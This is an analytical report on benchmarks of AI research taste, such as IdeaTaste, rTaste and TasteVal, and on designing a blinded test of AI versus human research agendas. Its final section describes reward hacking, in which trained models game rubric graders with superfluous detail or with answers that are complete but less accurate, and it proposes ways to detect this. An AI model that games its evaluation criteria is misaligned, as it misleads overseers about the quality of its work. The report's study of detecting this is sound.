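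The human papers had two advantages. First, each could match any of the thousand or more others in its area, while the agents usually had 300 proposals to match it. When the team enlarged some groups up to 17 times to check this, the scores rose but leveled off well below the human level. The second advantage, which is harder to remove, is that authors writing in August 2026 could respond to papers and AI models that had appeared since January, while the agents were limited to a collection that ended in 2025.

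The agents came much closer to human papers on problems than on methods. One 2026 paper dealt with models that keep only some of their parts in fast memory and lose time loading the others. Its solution was to train the model to reuse recently loaded parts. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts to load in advance. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the agents' main weakness is turning a known problem into a concrete approach.

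That conclusion depends partly on who chose the problem. The team compared human papers in automated research with an equal number of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents. The human papers covered 200 tasks. Agents that received assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals covered 192, while agents that chose their own topics covered only 36. So the agents could work across a field when someone gave them topics, but tended to concentrate on a small part of it on their own.

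### Is matching the crowd the right goal?

A proposal that matches no human paper might be a bad idea or a good one that nobody has had. To tell the two apart, *IdeaTaste* gave 11 reviewers 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026, without saying which were by AI. Of the proposals, 48 shared an idea with a human paper and 48 did not. The table gives the average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

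| Score | 2026 papers | Proposals that matched a paper | Proposals that matched none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The team reads this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker, not overlooked opportunities, but the evidence is thin. Reviewers gave the two groups nearly the same scores for contribution and overall quality. The unmatched proposals scored lower on feasibility and expected success, but with 48 in each group, differences of five to eight points could be due to chance. When Si and colleagues had ideas carried out, reviewers' forecasts of success also had little relation to the results. The blinding was weak too, since reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as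 AI-written, along with 39% of the papers.

Comparing the six models gives a stronger reason to doubt that matching human ideas measures quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most ideas but had by far the lowest overall rating (22.5). DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few but had the highest (46.9), close to the human papers' 49.5. Reviewers saw only 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but a measure of taste shouldn't put the worst-rated model first. Vague proposals may be easier to match.

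Matching the field's choices is also an odd goal for a funder. A funder gains little from a system that recommends studies the field would do anyway, and the most valuable recommendation would be a good study that nobody else is planning. A field's choices also depend on what panels funded, so if panels penalize novelty, a system that copies the field will too. Still, a low score can be a useful warning, and if agents keep proposing work that nobody in the field would do, someone should find out why. The small number of tasks the agents chose for themselves is a problem whether or not the field is right.

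### Later impact

Another test is whether models can pick work that turns out to be influential. TastyBench, a 2025 benchmark, took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason and ranked them by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. Models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 read a short description of each paper's idea, without its results, and chose between pairs. Their choices had little relation to the citation ranking, whether they were told to pick the better project or the one that would earn citations faster.

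The papers were old enough that the models may have read them, or later work that cited them, during training, which should have raised the scores. But every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test left out the unsuccessful ideas that would have been easiest to reject, and this should have lowered the scores. Studies of grant scores have a similar gap because they leave out rejected projects.

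Trehan and Chopra rejected citations as a measure partly because they take years to build up. This delay is a serious problem for testing AI, because by the time an idea from 2026 has a citation record, new models will have been trained on text that mentions it, and the models that could have been tested on it fairly will be obsolete.

### Running the experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments by running the ones they proposed. It gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for five small experiments inspired by each paper. Each model worked both as a single researcher and as a team of agents. Before any experiment ran, the models set a pass mark for each one, estimated the chance of reaching it and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate AI agent then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked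 last, with at most 45 minutes on one chip for each. Three AI models judged the results.

The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were less good at choosing among their proposals. Their first choice was the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Their forecasts were better than guessing the average success rate, but a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions forecast about as accurately. The reading and searching that went into the proposals therefore hadn't measurably improved the forecasts.

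It is hard to say whether an experiment succeeded when its designers choose the pass mark. For one paper, four of the agents or teams designed essentially the same test, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis. Three had required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required eight and failed. Funders who ask for Heilmeier's midterm "exams" face the same problem if applicants set their own pass marks, because an applicant who sets a low mark can look more successful than one who sets a high mark.

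The study included no human researchers, so we can't tell whether people would have picked better experiments. AI judges decided which results were valuable, and LLM judges tend to favor AI work. The models also often chose the same obvious next step. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people. Its eight problems are typical of research at AI companies, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. On each problem, the model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill, which earlier benchmarks had mixed together.

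Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, using the same coding model and the same budget of 40 hours on one chip. They first spent 4–16 paid hours reading about the subject, and they couldn't use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. The score compares how much computing each side needed to reach the same result:

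compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. When the expert and the model finished with different results, Jaffe and Sherburn compared how long each took to reach the weaker one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to do what took the best expert 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert.

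The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Most of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching good results with fewer experiments rather than in achieving better final results than people.

Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at *TasteVal*, while slightly older models judged proposals barely better than chance. The newer model may simply be better, but the tasks also give very different feedback. A researcher in *TasteVal* who picks a poor first experiment finds out within hours and tries something else, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that were easy to check. Someone comparing two safety proposals never learns which was better. This fits the results on AI-written ideas, where agents did best when a computer could score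 each attempt. A high *TasteVal* score is therefore weak evidence that a model could choose the better of two four-year projects.

### A single choice or a whole agenda

Each of these tests covers only part of what it takes to set a research agenda.

| Test | What the model chooses | Closest part of an agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The better of two finished proposals | Priority between two projects |
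| Trehan and Chopra | One of two next steps after a paper | The next project in one line of work |
| *IdeaTaste* | Its own proposal within a given area | How well many projects cover a field |
| TastyBench | The published idea that earned citations faster | Priority between two projects |
| Kanke | Five small experiments, in order | A short list of priorities |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A series of experiments on a set problem | Changing plans as results come in |

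A model that can pick the better of two projects may still build a poor agenda, because the value of one project can depend on which others are funded. Suppose a study of gut bacteria in antidepressant patients is worth 10 points, a near-copy of it is worth 9 alone but only 1 once the first is finished, and a study of dosage is worth 6. A model that judged every pair correctly would rank the two bacteria studies first and second. A funder with money for two studies would get 11 points by following that ranking, but 16 by funding the first bacteria study and the dosage study.

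*IdeaTaste* could detect this kind of overlap, since it scores whole groups of proposals, but each agent wrote a single proposal and none was responsible for the group. Kanke's agents did have to set priorities among five experiments, but they knew that all five would run, so a bad ranking had no consequences for them. In *TasteVal*, a wasted experiment does use up part of the budget, and the researcher can change course after each result. But the researcher can't decide whether the problem is worth solving, which is the first thing a DARPA program manager has to consider.

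Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by the evaluation group METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The companies may have reasons other than the models' ability, such as security or accountability. Either way, there is little practical experience with AI-set agendas to compare with these test results.

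## How could funders' criteria be turned into a test of AI research agendas?

A fair test would give an AI system and a group of human experts the same problems and resources. Reviewers who aren't told who wrote each agenda would then judge both sets by funders' criteria. Researchers have already tried most parts of this test separately. To combine them, the organizers have to decide who writes and judges the agendas, how many they need, and how to detect misleading scores.

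### One brief and one budget

Each brief should name a problem and the resources, and leave the choice of questions to the writer. For example, three hospitals and a laboratory of six people might have four years and $2.5 million to find out why an antidepressant helps only some patients. The brief shouldn't mention gut bacteria, genes or dosage, because the test is meant to measure how well the writer chooses among such explanations. Each writer submits three to five projects in order of priority, with a budget and a stopping rule for each.

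The stated resources replace NIH's Factor 3, since an AI system has no track record to assess. Baig and colleagues set a similar budget, asking reviewers to score AI safety proposals as four-month projects for two people, each with $15,000 a month for computing and no access to Anthropic's internal tools or data. They also told reviewers not to penalize a proposal for running slightly too long, since someone could trim it later. A test of feasibility should drop that allowance, because it should measure whether the plan fits the resources.

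The human writers need more time and a stronger incentive than Si and colleagues' writers had. Organizers could pay each expert for 20 hours and promise to fund the best agenda. The AI system should get the same sum to spend on computing. Experts could use AI to search the literature but not to choose their questions. Adding a third group, of experts with unrestricted use of AI, would be closer to how scientists now work, but it would increase the number of agendas by half.

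The AI system and the people it is compared with could each write as many drafts as they liked but would submit only one, and the AI system should choose its own without help. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's Fellows Program. The selectors weren't told that an AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th of 74 and the other came last. But the team had picked the two from the system's 40, so the ranks partly reflect the team's judgment, and two proposals are too few to show how the system compares with people.

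### Hiding who wrote what

All agendas should follow the same template and word limit. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. The plans grew much longer, partly because a longer plan is more likely to satisfy any given criterion, so the team penalized plans over 750 words but let the model reason at any length beforehand. An agenda with several projects needs more room, perhaps 2,000 words, but the limit should be just as firm.

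An editor then rewrites every agenda in the same plain style, and someone checks that the content is intact. Matching the style may still favor one side. Baig and colleagues did this with human and AI proposals in a side study, and suspected that it had helped the AI proposals by restricting which ideas could fit.

Baig and colleagues scored proposals on a scale where 1 meant a "typical LLM idea" and 5 meant the work of a full-time researcher. That was reasonable when AI had written every proposal, but if people had written some of them, the scale would push reviewers to guess the author before choosing a score. Organizers could instead define the scores using a few old agendas that a funder accepted or rejected.

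After scoring, reviewers guess whether a person or an AI wrote each agenda. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the organizers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak agenda or a dislike of AI.

Polished prose can also raise scores, even when reviewers don't know who wrote it. To measure this effect, an editor could prepare a rough and a polished version of each of 12 agendas, keeping the content the same. Five reviewers would read each version, and no one would read both versions of the same agenda. Any consistent gap in scores would come from the writing. With these numbers, the organizers would probably detect an effect of about half a standard deviation.

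### Three scores and no total

Reviewers would score importance assuming every project succeeds, novelty compared with existing work, and feasibility assuming the stated resources are available. NIH combines novelty with importance, which suits a funder, but doing so here would hide the clearest difference found so far between AI and human ideas. The organizers should report the three averages separately and ask reviewers for an overall judgment instead of calculating one from the other scores.

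An overall score can hide losses on individual criteria. Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the model before and after training, for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time overall and 77% of the time for meeting the goal's requirements, but only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility, because training had made the plans more complicated. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar pattern in other training with rubrics (lists of scoring criteria), where some parts of the score fell as the total rose.

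Reviewers who favor their own field can also distort the comparison. Suppose six reviewers read each agenda, and each adds a point to agendas that put their own field first. If five are microbiologists and one is a geneticist, agendas that start with bacteria gain 0.83 points on average and those that start with genes gain 0.17. An AI system that usually starts with bacteria would then lead by up to two-thirds of a point because of who was on the panel. The organizers should give every agenda the same mix of specialties and record each reviewer's field, so that they can see the bias if microbiologists and geneticists rank the same agendas in opposite orders.

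Reviewers should score alone before any discussion in pairs, so that the organizers can see whether talking changed the scores for the better.

### Checking novelty and feasibility

To judge novelty, a specialist should assume that each project was copied and search for the earlier work, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. The search will miss projects that are obvious but unpublished. To find these, Kanke gave six models a recent paper and asked each to list ten follow-up experiments. Of the experiments that the AI agents had proposed, 44% matched one on the lists, and most of those had not been published. In the antidepressant test, several psychiatrists and a few models could list the projects they expect before anyone reads an agenda. A project on those lists may deserve funding, but it should not score highly for novelty.

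The search results also help show whether reviewers penalize novelty, since they don't depend on how much a reviewer likes an agenda. If two agendas do equally well on importance and in small trials, but the one the search found more unusual gets a lower overall score, reviewers may be penalizing novelty. One pair proves little, so the organizers would look for this pattern across all the agendas. Reviewers could also favor novelty. In Baig and colleagues' data, researchers tended to prefer the proposals that AI models had rated as more novel, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, though those researchers weren't deciding how to spend a grant.

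To test feasibility, the organizers could pay for the first step of two projects from each agenda, chosen at random because writers may put their safest project first. If the plan is to recruit 400 patients at three hospitals in three years, one hospital should recruit about seven in two months. If it finds only two, the timetable is almost certainly wrong, because a hospital recruiting at the planned rate would find two or fewer only about 2% of the time. The organizers would learn little about the project's importance from this test.

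Such trials are cheap in computing research. In Kanke's study, proposing five small experiments and having them run cost an average of $15 with a single agent and $24 with a team of agents. Medical trials cost far more, so a test might include them for only a few briefs.

The organizers, not the writers, should set the pass marks, and independent readers should judge what each result shows. Kanke's reviewers found that half of the sound experiments that missed their pass mark still gave useful evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, and that a fifth of those that met it left the question open.

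### Judging the agenda as a whole

Program managers then read each complete agenda, without seeing the scores for single projects, and score its coverage, overlap, order and stopping rules. *Project2Task* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring a whole agenda in this way. Its planner divides a broad project into about three research tasks and maps which tasks depend on others. An AI research system then carried out the tasks and wrote papers, and an LLM judge scored each set of papers from 1 to 10 for coherence, coverage, overlap, consistency and division of work. Sets based on the planner's tasks averaged 7.15, compared with 4.58 when the research system received only the broad brief.

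This is limited evidence, since there were only ten briefs and no human judges or human agendas. The judge also scored finished papers, which depend on how well the research system performed. The scoring still covers most of what a program manager would look for, except stopping rules.

The managers could judge coverage by listing the plausible explanations before they read any agendas. If they list six, and all five projects in an agenda are on gut bacteria, the agenda covers one of the six.

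A measure of overlap should catch two near-copies in an otherwise varied set. Suppose two of an agenda's five projects have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The average over all ten pairs is only 0.27, which makes the overlap look minor. Averaging each project's similarity to its closest neighbor gives 0.48. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest match for this reason when choosing a varied set of directions for a community of researchers.

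The order of projects should depend on both logic, because no project should need the results of a later one, and priority. AI systems may not think much about priority. Kanke's agents gave the top rank to the experiment they had written first in 47% of cases, compared with 20% by chance, and the experiments they wrote first tended to be the obvious ones. The organizers could give some managers the projects in random order and ask them to arrange them. If the managers' order agrees with the writer's no more often than chance, the writer's priorities carry little information.

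To test the stopping rules, the organizers could invent a result, such as the patient comparison finding no difference in gut bacteria, and give it to two managers who have read the same agenda. Each manager decides separately, from the agenda alone, which projects should continue. If one cancels the mouse experiments and the other keeps them, the rule is too vague to use. Kanke suggests a more demanding version, in which agents and human researchers get the same research budget to divide among their own experiments and can change course after the first results. This version would be practical for computing experiments but would take years in a hospital.

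A narrow agenda made of strong projects will get high scores for its projects but low scores from the managers. Narrowness may be a common problem with AI-written agendas. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five AI methods and five models. The average distance between ideas in the same research area was 7.5% smaller for the AI ideas than for human papers, although the instructions asked for novelty. Four of the models were small open ones, but the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, also produced a narrower range of ideas than people did. The human papers had many different authors, so one person's agenda might be just as narrow.

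A system can also be narrow across agendas, if it gives nearly the same answer to the same brief every time. The organizers should therefore give it at least one brief more than once and compare the agendas.

### How many agendas and how many reviewers?

Suppose that a single review score has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 comes from the agenda and 0.8 from disagreement between reviewers. This matches the reliability of about 0.2 that many studies of grant review have found. If k reviewers score each agenda, the average score has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/k. The number of agendas needed on each side is

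n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.8/k) / d²

Here d is the smallest gap between the AI and human averages that the test should detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. For a gap of 0.5 standard deviations, n is about 63 × (0.2 + 0.8/k). With three reviewers (k = 3), n is 29.3, so the test needs 30 agendas per side.

The table also estimates the experts' time, assuming 20 hours to write each human agenda and two hours for each review. The last column gives the chance that reviewers rank two agendas correctly when their merit differs by one standard deviation (√0.2, or about 0.45).

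| Reviewers per agenda | Agendas per side | Reviews in all | Expert hours in all | Chance of ranking two agendas correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 126 | 1,512 | 64% |
| 3 | 30 | 180 | 960 | 73% |
| 5 | 23 | 230 | 920 | 79% |
| 10 | 18 | 360 | 1,080 | 87% |

Adding reviewers reduces only the noise from reviewers. The agendas also vary, so the test would need 13 agendas per side even with unlimited reviewers. Because experts take so long to write agendas, using about five reviewers per agenda takes the least total expert time here. If an extra agenda took no more time than an extra review, it would be most efficient to compare two groups using many agendas with one reviewer each.

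A funder choosing between two particular agendas would need about 22 reviewers per agenda to rank them correctly 95% of the time. Collecting 60 more agendas wouldn't make that choice more reliable. A test with 63 agendas per side and one reviewer per agenda could therefore show that an AI system is better on average and still be a poor way to pick its best agenda.

Other choices can make the test larger. Detecting a gap half as big takes four times as many agendas, or 91 per side with five reviewers. Testing importance, novelty and feasibility separately makes it more likely that a gap will appear by chance, and correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the number from 23 per side to 31. Each brief should go to both sides, and the test should use many briefs, since 23 agendas on one disease would show only how the system does on that disease.

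Finding no gap wouldn't prove the two sides are equal. With 23 agendas per side and five reviewers each, the margin of error is about 0.35 standard deviations. The organizers should report that margin, especially for feasibility, where earlier comparisons were too small to rule out a weakness.

### A rubric drawn from accepted papers

The test would be much cheaper if an LLM judge could check each agenda against a list of questions. *Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) made such lists from 200 papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, selected for special presentation in 2025. For each paper, a language model extracted the basic idea and the research plan, then turned the plan into yes-or-no questions about the introduction, earlier literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. Other models received only the idea and wrote their own plans. A plan's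 score is the share of questions answered "yes" in each section, averaged over the five sections.

GPT-5 scored 62% with a one-line instruction, GPT-5-mini 57%, and six other models between 19% and 46%. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models probably couldn't recall them. The LLM judge agreed closely with human graders, though the team checked this on only ten plans.

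The scores measure how closely a plan resembles what successful authors did. One paper studied whether "jailbreaks," prompts that get past a model's refusals, also make its answers worse. GPT-5's plan lost a mark because it didn't include an analysis of whether the damage grows with task difficulty. That analysis is sensible, but a good study could leave it out. The team tried to limit the questions to what any valid plan would need. Eight experts, who each checked one paper, rated the questions at 4 or more out of 5 on average. Still, a plan with a better approach than the authors' would lose marks. A rubric made from funded agendas would have the same bias, and would repeat any penalty for novelty in the funder's past decisions.

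*Idea2Plan* also leaves out much of what funders care about. It gives the model the research idea, so the model doesn't have to choose a direction. It omits timelines, logistics and human expertise, which are central to feasibility, because a language model can't easily determine them.

Questions can also be too easy. If a question and its criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn credit by rephrasing the question. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from each paper's goal and background and its criteria from the methods and experiments. This reduced the share of criteria that leaked into the question to 3.7%, compared with 11.9–34.1% in earlier datasets.

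A checklist would be most useful for things that every sound agenda needs, such as a budget that adds up, a control group, and a calculation of how many patients to enroll. Reviewers can then spend their time on importance and novelty, where a list of expected answers would do the most harm.

### When a model trains on the rubric

Funders publish their criteria, so a developer could train a model to satisfy them. Such training can bring real improvement at first. Goel and colleagues trained their model on research goals from 6,872 machine learning papers, with a copy of the original model grading each plan against a rubric. Human experts preferred the resulting plans. But when training continued past about 120 steps, the copy's scores kept rising while those from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped improving on some measures. Later plans had more superfluous detail, which may have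 raised the copy's scores. The stronger grader's ratings of the plans' efficiency in cost and effort also fell, while the copy's ratings rose.

Disagreement between two graders is a useful warning, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for it routinely during training. Every 20 training steps, the model answers new questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from another developer grade the answers. The share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects shows how far the model has learned to produce answers that suit its training judge in particular.

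A stronger judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with a rubric and a fairly accurate judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

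These were medical answers, and nobody has repeated the experiment with research agendas. But the same thing could easily happen with agendas. A model could learn to add a risk section, a list of milestones and a paragraph on ethics to every agenda, without choosing better projects.

The organizers should have some reviewers judge each agenda overall, without the scoring form, to detect systems that have learned to score well without writing better agendas. If a new version gains a full point on the form but these reviewers rate it no higher than the old version, the system has probably learned the form. The same is true if its feasibility scores rise but its projects do no better in small trials. The form should also deduct marks for faults, such as a project that adds nothing to the others. Developers will eventually train on any published brief, so each round of the test needs new briefs.
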